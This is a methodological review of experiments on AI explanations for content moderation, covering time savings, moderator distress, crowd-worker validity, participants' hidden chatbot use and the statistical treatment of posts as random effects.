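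2. Make the sham look like the real thing. For highlighting, mark the same number of random words. For written reasons, use a fluent sentence of similar length that only restates the verdict, such as "This post contains language that breaks the rule on insults."
3. Record the decision, then ask for a rating of the explanation before the participant learns anything about the correct answer. Ask only a random half of the participants for ratings, because the question itself may make people read the explanations more carefully.
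4. Compare real and sham explanations twice, once on accuracy and once on ratings.
5. Publish the planned comparisons before collecting any data, including how the answers to several questions will be combined into one score.

If people rate real explanations higher than sham ones but make no better decisions with them, the real explanations are only more pleasing. Real explanations could also improve decisions without earning higher ratings, in which case a researcher who collected only ratings would have abandoned explanations that worked.

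Researchers also test whether people notice mistakes. For each post, they show some participants a correct explanation and others an incorrect one, then check which gets the higher rating. Comparing ratings within the same post matters because easy posts tend to produce both correct decisions and satisfied participants. Across a mixed set of posts, ratings and accuracy can therefore rise together even if nobody can tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

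Fixing the analysis in advance matters because questionnaires produce many results to choose from. Papenmeier's nine groups allow 36 comparisons on each of her several measures. At the usual 5% level, about two of those 36 would look significant even if the groups did not differ. A researcher with separate scores for trust, usefulness, understanding and control can nearly always find one that improved.

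### What ratings are good for

Ratings are the right measure for questions about people's opinions. A platform that wants to know whether moderators will use an optional tool should ask them, since an accurate explanation cannot improve a decision if nobody opens it. If two formats lead to equally good decisions, it makes sense to choose the one moderators prefer.

Ratings and comments can also reveal defects that an accuracy figure would not. The experts who read explanations for Di Bonaventura and colleagues could say that a reason contradicted itself or relied on a stereotype, so a developer would know what to fix. Low ratings for one type of post can show researchers where to look for bad explanations. High ratings are less informative, because people give them both to correct explanations and to explanations that have convinced them of something false.

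## Time, effort and distress

An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be worth having if it saves moderators time or makes hateful posts less distressing to review.

### Faster decisions at Snapchat

The best evidence on time comes from the Snapchat experiment, in which each of the 25 moderators judged 800 posts shown alone, 800 shown with the policy rule and 800 shown with tagged spans. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately mistagged some harmless posts by adding a false tag or deleting one that showed the post's author rejecting an insult. In some hateful posts they tagged the wrong words, so that, for example, an attack on Muslim countries looked like an attack on the post author's trans boyfriend.

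The moderators worked at very different speeds. Without explanations, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. To keep these differences from swamping a small effect, the researchers used a *mixed-effects model*, which gives each moderator a separate baseline:

time = b₀ + b₁·E + b₂·L + u + error

E is 1 if the moderator saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the post, and u is how much slower or faster than average that moderator is. To test the effect of the explanation, b₁, the researchers checked whether the model fitted the times significantly better with b₁ than without it. They also compared each moderator's times with and without explanations.

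| Explanation | Average change per post | Moderators clearly faster | No clear change | Clearly slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 s | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged spans | −1.34 s | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Tagged spans cut the average review time of 18.14 seconds per post by 7.4%. At that rate, a moderator would finish eight hours of reviewing about 35 minutes earlier. Showing the policy rule saved no time, presumably because these moderators already knew it. Accuracy did not change significantly with either explanation, even on hateful posts with wrong tags. Each condition had about 2,000 decisions on such posts, so if the tags had often misled moderators, accuracy would probably have dropped measurably.

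The standard error of the 1.34-second saving is 0.32, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.0 seconds. This interval is probably too narrow, because the model allows for differences in moderators' baseline times but assumes that tags change everyone's time by the same number of seconds. If the true saving varied between moderators with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, which is plausible given how much their speeds differed, the interval would run from about zero to 2.7 seconds.

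The order of the conditions clearly affected the individual results:

| When the moderator saw tagged spans | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second or third | 7 | 9 | 0 |

All three moderators who were slower with tags had started with them. One of the three said they had ignored the explanations, so the tags are unlikely to be the cause. More likely, these moderators were still getting used to the posts; nearly half of the 25 moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review. Practice probably also explains some of the gains among those who saw the tags later.

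The average saving is safer from this problem because the researchers rotated the order. Tags came first for nine moderators and plain posts for eight. If the first condition had cost everyone five extra seconds per post, that imbalance would have shifted the average by only 0.2 seconds, and against the tags. The researchers also discarded the first 20 posts in each condition as a warm-up. (This is 2.5% of the posts, although the paper prints 0.025%.)

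In the survey, 21 moderators (84%) preferred tagged spans, although only nine were clearly faster with them. Another 8% preferred the policy rule. While 60% said they used the tags consistently, 80% looked at the policy rule only when in doubt. Moderators complained about incorrect tags and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context.

### Slower decisions among crowd workers

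Explanations often slow crowd workers down. In BiasX, Zhang and colleagues found that full explanations added more than four seconds to the median time per post, an increase of about 40%. A one- or two-word hint naming the targeted group added almost as much.

| Help | Median time per post | Participants who found the task mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 s | Not given in the text |
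| Targeted group only | 14.6 s | 56% |
| Full explanation, by model or expert | About 15 s | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody needs four seconds to read a word or two, so the extra time must have gone into thinking. I find this mostly convincing, since even the full explanation "Implies women are physically weak" takes little more than a second to read. The ratings of mental demand also support their argument, because participants given a hint have to work out what might be wrong with the post, which a full sentence would explain. The 15-point gap in those ratings is only just larger than its margin of error of about 13 points.

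But the hint left overall accuracy unchanged despite the extra thought. Some participants may have spent the four seconds wondering whether to believe it. A longer decision time is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has made people usefully more careful. People also slow down when a case is difficult, as Davidson found with pairs of posts shown without explanations. An experimenter could separate reading from thinking by timing people with a sham explanation of the same length as the real one.

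Expert explanations did improve decisions in BiasX, so the question is whether the gain was worth the time. If we treat the medians as averages, each additional correct label took about 90 seconds of extra work. On the hard posts alone it would have taken just under a minute, assuming the explanations took equally long to use there. Zhang and colleagues sensibly suggest showing explanations only on hard posts.

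Several differences could explain why the Snapchat moderators sped up and these participants slowed down. Tagged spans sit inside the post, where the moderator is already looking. The moderators also had 800 posts to get used to each format, while the crowd workers had 30, most of them chosen for being hard. Carton and colleagues concluded that highlighting made Wikipedia comments easier for crowd workers to judge, so not every format burdens them.

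### Medians, logarithms and outliers

If a moderator spends 10 seconds on each of nine posts and 310 seconds on a tenth because the phone rings, her mean time per post is 40 seconds and her median is 10. The median better describes how she works, which is a good reason to report it.

A platform that pays moderators by the hour needs to know the average time per post as well as the median. A tool might save two seconds on nine posts in ten but add a minute on the tenth, because its explanation prompts the moderator to check something. The median would fall by two seconds, but the average would rise by more than four. If a study reported only medians, the tool would appear to save time even though the platform would lose money by using it.

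Taking logarithms of the times also reduces the influence of very long ones, and it expresses the saving as a percentage instead of in seconds. The difference is large at Snapchat, where a saving of 1.34 seconds would be 20% of the fastest moderator's time but only 3% of the slowest one's. A saving of 7.4% would be half a second for the fastest and 3.3 seconds for the slowest. Calabrese and colleagues modelled seconds, so their 7.4% describes the average post, not what each moderator can expect.

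They also removed any time more than three standard deviations from the moderator's own average. This rule works with hundreds of posts per person but would fail in a short study. The interrupted post in the example is only 2.85 standard deviations above the average, because its long time also inflates the standard deviation. With ten posts, no single time can be further from the average than that. An outlier rule can also bias a comparison if it removes more slow decisions from one condition than from another. The numbers were similar at Snapchat.

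In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, when the advice was correct, participants took a median of 204 seconds with a single suggestion and 236 seconds with arguments for and against. Whether this borderline difference counts as significant depends on the analysis, with p = 0.064 on logged times and p = 0.0498 on a one-tailed test of ranks.

### How researchers measure discomfort and workload

The Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE) is one of two questionnaires common in this research. It asks people how strongly they feel six pleasant and six unpleasant emotions, such as happiness, sadness or anger. Researchers usually give it before and after the task and look at the change.

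The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale can run in the opposite direction from the others. If 7 means "completely successful", adding up the six answers makes people who felt successful look more burdened. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), a study of software for researchers, reversed this item before analysis.

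In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used both questionnaires to ask whether explanations harm some moderators more than others. Their 283 crowd workers, about half of them Asian, judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. Six were hateful according to the reference labels. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw highlighted words, and a third saw a counterfactual, such as the same tweet with "corona virus" in place of "chinese virus". The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because software-generated ones were often nonsense or strayed too far from the tweet.

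| | Prediction only | Highlighting | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in unpleasant feelings (scale of 6 to 30) | 3.42 | 1.70 | 2.91 |
| Rise in agreement with stereotypes (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Two of these figures, 2.91 and 0.13, are calculated from the separate averages for Asian and non-Asian participants.

Highlighting halved the rise in unpleasant feelings (p = 0.033). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it let people glance at the worst words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, highlighting might also lead moderators to read less carefully than they need to.

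Unpleasant feelings rose by 4.11 points among Asian participants who saw counterfactuals and by 1.74 points among non-Asian participants who saw them. The Asian participants were also faster, taking 257 seconds over the 12 tweets compared with 349 for the others. The researchers warn that this could give platforms a financial incentive to assign hateful posts to the people those posts attack.

The stereotype measure is hard to interpret. Participants rated three statements before the task and paraphrases of them afterwards. The researchers counted increases in agreement but treated decreases as zero, so someone who moved up a point on one statement and down a point on another would score as more prejudiced. Inconsistent answers alone can therefore produce a positive score. Two of the three statements were also about the Chinese Communist Party, and a person can agree that it spies on innocent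 people without holding a stereotype about Asians.

The workload results don't show much either. Asian and non-Asian participants reported significantly different workloads without explanations, but not with them. The paper suggests that explanations may remove the disparity, but only a test for an interaction between explanations and participant group could show that. The paper also describes the workload score as a plain sum of the six answers and doesn't mention reversing the performance item.

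The preprint reports average accuracy of 47.6% with highlighting and 46.5% with counterfactuals, and calls the difference significant (t = 2.31). But the averages and standard deviations printed beside that result imply a t of about 0.70, which is far from significant, so either those figures or the test must be wrong. In the abstract of the published version, Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that highlighting generally performs better, but the accuracy result is not reliable support for that until someone rechecks the data, which the researchers have made public.

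Both scores are also below the 50% that participants would have reached by agreeing with every prediction. The scoring may partly explain this. Participants could answer that a tweet was hateful but not anti-Asian, and the researchers counted that answer as a judgment of hate. Because the reference labels covered only anti-Asian hate, a participant who correctly noticed that a tweet insulted someone else would be marked wrong.

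Five measures, three conditions and two groups of participants allow about 30 simple comparisons, of which one or two should look significant by chance. None of the significant results the paper emphasizes has a p-value below 0.01. The lower discomfort in the highlighting condition is worth testing again, but I wouldn't design a moderation tool around it yet.

### Softening what moderators read

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that hides the target of a hateful comment and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. Eighty Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The comparison group saw the original comments with targets highlighted and offensive phrases underlined, so the experiment tested whether altering the text protects people better than marking it.

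| Version of the comments | Change in SPANE balance | Change in fatigue score | Time for 100 comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with highlighting | −10.1 | +6.5 | 18.1 min | 79% |
| Target hidden | −8.0 | +4.0 | 18.1 min | 75% |
| Offensive phrases softened | −10.2 | +5.6 | 26.1 min | 80% |
| Both, with the original a click away | −10.7 | +6.8 | 25.2 min | 79% |

The SPANE balance, the score for pleasant feelings minus the score for unpleasant ones, fell sharply in every group. Neither it nor fatigue differed significantly between groups at the end. Yet participants rated the altered comments as less hateful, and 75% agreed that the softened phrases had protected their well-being. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. The two groups with softened phrases also spent about 40% longer on the comments, partly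 because they were trying to guess the original wording. Park and colleagues suggest that this extra exposure and effort may have cancelled out the relief.

Softening comments can also hide the evidence moderators need to judge them. In interviews, some participants who had seen only altered comments wanted to delete comments they had decided to keep, often because the system had covered or replaced a slur. Letting moderators click to see the original solves this, but half of the interviewed participants who had that option used it often, which removes much of the protection softening is meant to provide.

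Half-hour sessions can't show how months of moderation affect people. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a survey of moderators' mental health, attributes the risk to repeated exposure combined with pressure from employers and inadequate support. It recommends following moderators from their first day to their last, and studying what happens when employers limit workload or exposure. Such studies would also be useful for tools that save time. If tagged spans make moderators 7.4% faster and the platform uses the saved time for more posts, each moderator will read about 8% more posts a day.

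## Crowd workers as stand-ins for moderators

The Snapchat study is unusual in using only professional moderators. Most experiments on AI-assisted moderation use crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Prolific or Clickworker. Crowd workers differ from moderators in at least five ways, and these differences don't all bias the measured benefit of explanations in the same direction.

### Training, policy, practice, volume and consequences

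Training changes how people label. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled posts and then discussed their disagreements with a facilitator. By the fourth round, average agreement had risen from 68.75% to 93%. Some of that agreement may be chance, because hate speech was rare in the posts and two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. Inexperience can also affect a person's threshold for applying a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Explanations can correct a newcomer's threshold, but trained moderators need less correction, so studies of untrained people probably overstate how much explanations improve moderators' accuracy.

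Differences in policy knowledge bias results in the same direction. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites an experiment in which annotators shown Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly shifted their own opinions towards it. An explanation that names the broken rule can shift a crowd worker's opinion in the same way, but professionals such as Snapchat's moderators already know their rules.

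Short studies probably understate how much time explanations save, because a moderator would have weeks to learn when a highlight deserves attention.

The effect of volume is harder to predict. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three annotators through 3,565 tweets. For two of them, the length of runs of identical labels changed over time in a way that suggested labelling on autopilot. Half-hour experiments can't show whether a moderator on autopilot would benefit more from a highlighted threat than an alert crowd worker would, or would accept every flag without reading the post.

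A crowd worker's mistakes don't silence real users or leave threats online, as a moderator's can, so it is tempting to accept the AI's answer and move on. In BiasX, Zhang and colleagues gave participants another reason to do so by warning that work could be rejected if its labels "consistently disagree with the other annotators". A participant unsure what the others would say could reasonably treat the explanation as a clue, which would increase both the measured benefit of correct explanations and the measured harm of wrong ones.

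I expect crowd studies to overstate gains in accuracy and understate savings in time. The results of BiasX and the Snapchat study fit this pattern but don't establish it, because the two experiments also differed in their explanations and posts.

### Replacing "toxicity" with a real rule

Many experiments ask participants whether a post is toxic, but moderators don't usually answer that question. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that their task was very different from real moderation, in which trained people apply a community's standards, typically to posts that someone has reported.

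Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built Venire, a system that predicts which Reddit comments a team of moderators would disagree about, so that several of them can vote on those comments. The researchers first tested it on about 107,000 comments that MTurk workers had rated for toxicity. They considered rating toxicity too broad a task to represent moderation, partly because the survey did not clearly define toxicity.

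In a second test, 34 Prolific workers applied Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView, a large debating community, to comments from its moderation log. The rule bans rudeness or hostility towards other users. The workers first read condensed guidelines and answered three practice questions, each followed by the moderators' decision and a short reason. They then judged the comments, each shown with the original post and any comment it replied to, and could reopen the guidelines at any time.

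Workers often disagreed even when they had a real rule to apply. The researchers called a comment "high consensus" if at least five of six workers agreed on it, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that about 39% of the 200 test comments did not meet that threshold. Workers also earned ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether the others would agree. They were right 62% of the time, barely better than if they had always predicted agreement.

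Koshy and colleagues cite two studies in which moderators who judged the same comments disagreed with each other on 13% and 23% of them. The moderators' decisions differed from the comments' original outcomes 26% and 28% of the time. If a study uses one logged decision per comment as its reference label, a crowd worker who scores 75% may be doing about as well as a moderator.

Venire's task is a good model for experiments on explanations because participants learn the rule before they see any AI help, which removes much of the benefit that comes merely from teaching them the rule. Newcomers do get that benefit, though. Of six moderators from other communities who tried the system while acting as new r/ChangeMyView moderators, four said its predictions helped them understand the community's norms. The researchers chose Rule 2 partly because it needs little context, so the result may not extend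 to rules that require reading a whole thread.

### Workers who disagree with themselves

Crowd workers often change their answers even when no AI is involved. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had Prolific workers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 who started, 16 finished both rounds. When labelling 50 texts as offensive or not offensive, workers gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases. Two different workers agreed with each other only slightly less often, 68.3% of the time. An earlier study of hate speech by the same lead author found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%.

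A few careless participants cannot explain the inconsistency, because no one was more than 81.5% consistent across the study's four labelling tasks. But the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably label ordinary posts more consistently.

This inconsistency hides part of any real effect. Suppose each worker has a settled view of every text, and each answer departs from that view with probability *e*. Two answers then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), and a difference of 25.6% gives an *e* of about 15%. If *p* is the share of settled views that match the reference labels,

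measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

An explanation that raised *p* by 10 percentage points would raise measured accuracy by only 7 points. If moderators waver less than crowd workers, a crowd study of difficult posts will understate the explanation's effect on moderators.

Some participants in a sequential design would change their answer even without advice, which can also be mistaken for reliance. This change should be smaller over a few seconds than over two weeks. Experimenters can measure it by asking participants to judge some posts again without advice.

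### Who is in the pool

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used the same MTurk toxicity ratings as Venire's first test to ask how the makeup of a review panel affects different users. The 16,221 respondents had rated each comment's toxicity and said whether it should be removed. For identical comments, the estimated chance that a respondent wanted removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for others.

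The researchers then simulated 2,000 teams of 20 reviewers for each team composition they tested. Each comment went to one team member who had rated it, and that person's recorded answer decided whether it stayed up. "Protection" is the percentage by which removing comments reduces the toxicity a group perceives.

| Simulated pool of reviewers | Protection for women | Protection for men |
|---|---|---|
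| Matches the US population | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Matches Reddit moderators, mostly men | 12.1% | 15.0% |

As the share of men in the reviewer pool rose from 10% to 90%, protection for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In the four realistic pools that Chen and Lee tested, protection was 9.3% to 11.4% for LGB users and 14% to 18% for other users. LGB users were better protected than other users only when about 40% of the reviewers were LGB.

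These effects are large, given that the groups differ by only two or three percentage points in how often they want a comment removed. The groups may want different comments removed, but the method could also produce part of the result. Each comment had only about five raters, one of whom became its reviewer. A woman who rated a comment as very toxic would tend to remove it, and her rating would also count towards the toxicity that women perceived. The paper's main text doesn't mention leaving that rating out. The same overlap could make small groups look less protected, because their members would seldom be the reviewer. The pattern persisted when Chen and Lee simulated panels of several reviewers, using a model to estimate the missing votes, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

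More importantly for studies of explanations, they also found that women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though women did not rate the comments as more toxic. Women therefore had a lower threshold for removal. An explanation that makes everyone readier to call a post a violation could improve the decisions of a lenient pool and worsen those of a strict one. Random assignment makes the comparison between conditions fair for the people in the study, but the result may not apply to a different pool. In BiasX, about 80% of participants were white and 53% were men.

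### Error or disagreement with the policy

Political views also mattered. In BiasX, more liberal participants were more accurate on the easy posts and on both kinds of hard ones. If conservative participants had only wanted more evidence before calling a post toxic, they should have done worse on the toxic posts but better on the harmless ones. A difference in threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, at least if the scores only separate toxic from non-toxic. If they use the study's four labels, a higher threshold could also lower accuracy on harmless posts, because choosing "Allow" instead of "Lenient" for an angry but harmless post would count as an error. The paper doesn't state which scoring this comparison uses.

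A moderator makes an error if she knows that the policy bans a joke but leaves it up because she finds it harmless. The BiasX participants, however, had only short definitions of the four labels. Reasonable people could interpret those definitions differently for some posts, and I would not count such differences as errors.

Experimenters could separate these cases by asking whether each post breaks the rule and then whether it should be removed. Someone who answers "yes" and then "no" understands the rule but disagrees with it. Someone who answers "no" to both may have missed the stereotype or read the rule differently. If the political gap appears only in answers to the second question, it is a difference of opinion.

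Abercrombie and colleagues proposed another way to tell error from disagreement. People who disagree with others but answer consistently probably have different views, while people who also contradict themselves probably find the text ambiguous or aren't paying attention. In the first test of this idea, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories did not significantly match the patterns of agreement. The researchers also hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on the offensive-language texts.

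### Qualification tests, attention checks and pay

Researchers usually try to remove careless participants before or during the study. BiasX admitted only US workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. These workers completed four practice rounds and then had to label two straightforward posts correctly without help. Of 731 workers, 603 passed and 490 took part in the main study. The researchers then removed those who failed the qualification questions in the main study, which left 454. Such a test makes the group more like trained moderators, but it can also remove attentive people who disagreed with the researchers.

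Requiring thousands of approved tasks also selects people who take studies for a living. The 408 Prolific workers in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) had made an average of about 1,750 submissions in just over three years. People with that much experience can recognise an attention check and often guess what a study is testing. They may also have seen some of the posts before, since many experiments draw on the same public collections. Researchers can at least exclude anyone who took part in their pilot or an earlier version of the study.

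Attention checks can change the behaviour a study is trying to measure. When Carton and colleagues collected the opinions they used as reference labels, they hid instructions in two of the comments, telling people which label to choose, and paid 50 cents for each one followed. They left these checks out of the main experiment because people who expect a hidden instruction have to read every word, so highlighting can no longer save them time. Instead, the researchers relied on the bonus for correct answers. When they repeated the analysis without the 22 of 480 participants whose accuracy was unusually low, the results hardly changed.

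If the reference label is the majority's opinion, a bonus for correct answers also rewards people for guessing what others think. That suited Carton's task, but it wouldn't suit a study of how people apply a rule. Koshy and colleagues instead paid a $22.50 bonus for completing all four parts of their study, which doubled a worker's base pay, and 32 of the 34 participants finished.

### Participants who use AI themselves

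A newer problem is that participants may ask a chatbot for the answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model in a text-summarising task. Later estimates depend heavily on the platform and the method.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk for admitting they used AI, for copying survey questions and pasting in outside text, or for pasting something for every written answer. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting for another MTurk group, at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless written answers, such as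 "yes" to an open question.

Sehgal and colleagues measured ChatGPT use more directly. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with the same people's Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions up to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true figure could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. However, selecting weekly ChatGPT users may have inflated the estimate.

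Software may also replace the participant entirely. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys with coherent, plausible answers, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the paper overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One member of this group works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

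Such programs seem rare so far. According to *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* from Retraction Watch, Sehgal and colleagues cite a study that found such programs made up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, though that study too has authors employed by Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. Newer agents may do better.

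Moderation experiments are especially hard to protect from AI-assisted answers because participants usually answer by clicking a button, which leaves no pasted text to detect. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved fixed choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's own detector screens only open-ended answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies known to forbid AI.

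Even occasional AI use can distort an experiment on AI help, because the group without help is supposed to show what people can do alone. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 68% with an explanation, while a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If a share *s* of the decisions in the unaided group secretly come from the chatbot, that group's measured accuracy is

(1 − *s*) × 60% + *s* × 90%

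The explanation's true benefit is 8 percentage points. The table shows the benefit that researchers would measure.

| Share of decisions made by a chatbot | Only the unaided group uses it | Both groups use it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 points | 7.9 points |
| 8% | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 84% | −17.2 points | 1.3 points |

The damage is negligible at the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed, but at the rate Xu and Malkin found on MTurk, the explanation could appear to do serious harm. This is a worst case, because not everyone Xu and Malkin flagged would let a chatbot make every decision. Only 67% of flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots could answer that question, so many flagged participants had probably clicked carelessly, which also hides real effects.

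Secret AI use is unlikely to be equal in both groups, because people who already have an explanation on the screen have less reason to look for help elsewhere. Equal use would only shrink the benefit. Secret use also distorts measures of reliance, because a participant's "own" first answer may come from another model that makes the same mistakes as the AI being tested.

None of this affects Carton's experiment, which took place in 2018. For a new experiment, I would avoid MTurk unless the researchers can supervise participants, for instance on a video call. Asking people not to use AI is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none showed signs of using it, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference could be due to chance. Researchers could also run popular chatbots on the same posts and look for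 unaided participants who repeat the chatbots' unusual mistakes.

### Exposing low-paid workers to hateful material

These experiments pay people modest sums to read material that may upset them. The BiasX posts included racial slurs and a joke about the Holocaust. Workers were paid $3.50 for the whole task, a median of $14.40 an hour. Zhang and colleagues showed content warnings and had approval from their university's ethics board.

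Abercrombie and colleagues took further precautions. They recruited only adults, warned them in detail before they agreed to take part, and asked them to confirm that the material would not affect them badly. They kept the task short, paid more than the local living wage, and told participants they could leave at any time and still be paid.

The promise of payment matters because crowd workers depend on their approval ratings. BiasX required a rating of at least 98%, and Abercrombie and colleagues required 100%. A worker whose submission is rejected loses the fee and may lose access to later studies. Threatening to reject workers whose labels differ from the majority's therefore puts pressure on anyone who sincerely disagrees. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. Paying for suspicious data but excluding it from the analysis seems fairer than rejecting the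 submission.

Some safeguards also change who takes part. People targeted by a post may be more likely to decline after a warning or leave halfway. Nguyen's Asian participants reported a larger rise in unpleasant feelings than the others when they saw counterfactuals. If the people targeted are missing, an explanation can look less distressing than it would be for a moderation team that includes them. Researchers shouldn't weaken the warnings to keep them in the study, but they can report how many people left each condition and at which post.

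## How many participants, how many posts, and which analyses

BiasX had 454 participants, but its results on subtly toxic posts come from only ten posts. Platforms want to know whether explanations will help with future posts, so a result has to hold for new posts as well as new people. Recruiting more participants does little to show that it holds for new posts.

### Posts are a sample too

Wells (1999) uses the term *stimulus sampling* for including several examples of a category in an experiment, and argues that researchers need it whenever the examples may differ. Posts differ in difficulty, sometimes by more than participants differ in accuracy. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the difficulty of the conversations had a standard deviation of 0.48 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.10 for participants' accuracy without signals.

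Using the same posts in every condition mostly cancels out differences in difficulty, because a hard post lowers accuracy in all conditions. It does not cancel out differences in how much an explanation helps, so a different ten posts could have given BiasX a different average. In that study, expert explanations raised flagging four times as much on the post about a trans woman as on the Alabama joke, and the model's explanations helped people on the first post but misled them on the joke.

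Researchers often average each participant's answers over all the posts and compare the averages with a t-test, which accounts for variation between people but not between posts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that this produces far too many false positives, and suspect that it explains many failures to replicate psychological findings. Wolsiefer notes that the results apply to new participants "but only if the exact same stimuli are used".

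### A model with effects for participants and posts

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) proposed mixed-effects models as the remedy. The Snapchat study used one that gave each moderator a separate baseline. A model for accuracy can do the same for posts, and can also let the benefit of an explanation differ from post to post:

logit P(correct) = b₀ + b₁·E + b₂·H + b₃·E·H + u + v + w·E

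The first four terms are the regression used earlier to test whether explanations help more on hard posts, with E for the explanation and H for a hard post. The other three terms are new:

- u is how much more or less accurate this participant is than the average one.
- v is how much easier or harder this post is than others in its group.
- w is how much more or less the explanation helps on this post than on others in its group.

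Statisticians call these *random effects* because the model treats participants and posts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. In a within-subject study, the model should also let the effect of the explanation vary by participant.

Researchers often include u and v but leave out w, and so assume that an explanation helps equally on every post in a group. Guo and colleagues' model lets the effect of the signals vary by participant but not by conversation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested explanations on people trying to tell AI-written texts from human ones, also leaves out w. The omission matters little in that study, because the 1,277 participants judged 678 different texts between them, but it matters a great deal in a study with ten posts.

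### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, although the group size is close to that in BiasX. Two conditions have 113 participants each, and everyone judges the same ten hard posts. Accuracy is 7 percentage points higher with explanations. The true effect varies between posts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The uncertainty has two sources. The first is the participants' answers. Each condition has 1,130 decisions, and if about half of them are correct, the standard error of the difference is

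√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,130) = 2.1 points

This treats decisions by the same person as independent, so the true figure is probably a little higher. The second source is the choice of posts:

10 / √10 = 3.2 points

The second formula does not include the number of participants, so recruiting more of them cannot reduce this part of the standard error. The two parts combine to √(2.1² + 3.2²) = 3.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 14.4. The gain is clearly above zero for these ten posts, but the interval for new posts includes zero.

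| Design | Error from answers | Error from posts | Total | Chance of detecting a true 7-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 posts, 113 people per condition | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 45% |
| 10 posts, 1,130 people per condition | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 58% |
| 40 posts, 113 people, each judging all 40 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 40 posts, 113 people, each judging 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 76% |

The chance of detecting the gain rises from 45% to 58% with ten times as many participants, and to 76% with four times as many posts, even if no participant does extra work. The chances in the first two rows are slightly too high, because researchers would have to estimate the variation between posts from only ten posts.

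A t-test that ignores the posts would use the 2.1 points alone. If explanations had no average effect across all possible posts, the test would give a significant result in about 28% of such experiments, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,130 people per condition, this would rise to about 69%. A study with more participants would therefore be more likely to report an effect that is specific to its own posts.

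Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using so few posts. First, a small set let them recruit many participants and show clear differences between groups, though this doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new posts. Second, and more persuasively, labels in existing collections are noisy, and people have to write an expert explanation for every post. Using forty hard posts instead of twenty would have meant writing twenty more explanations.

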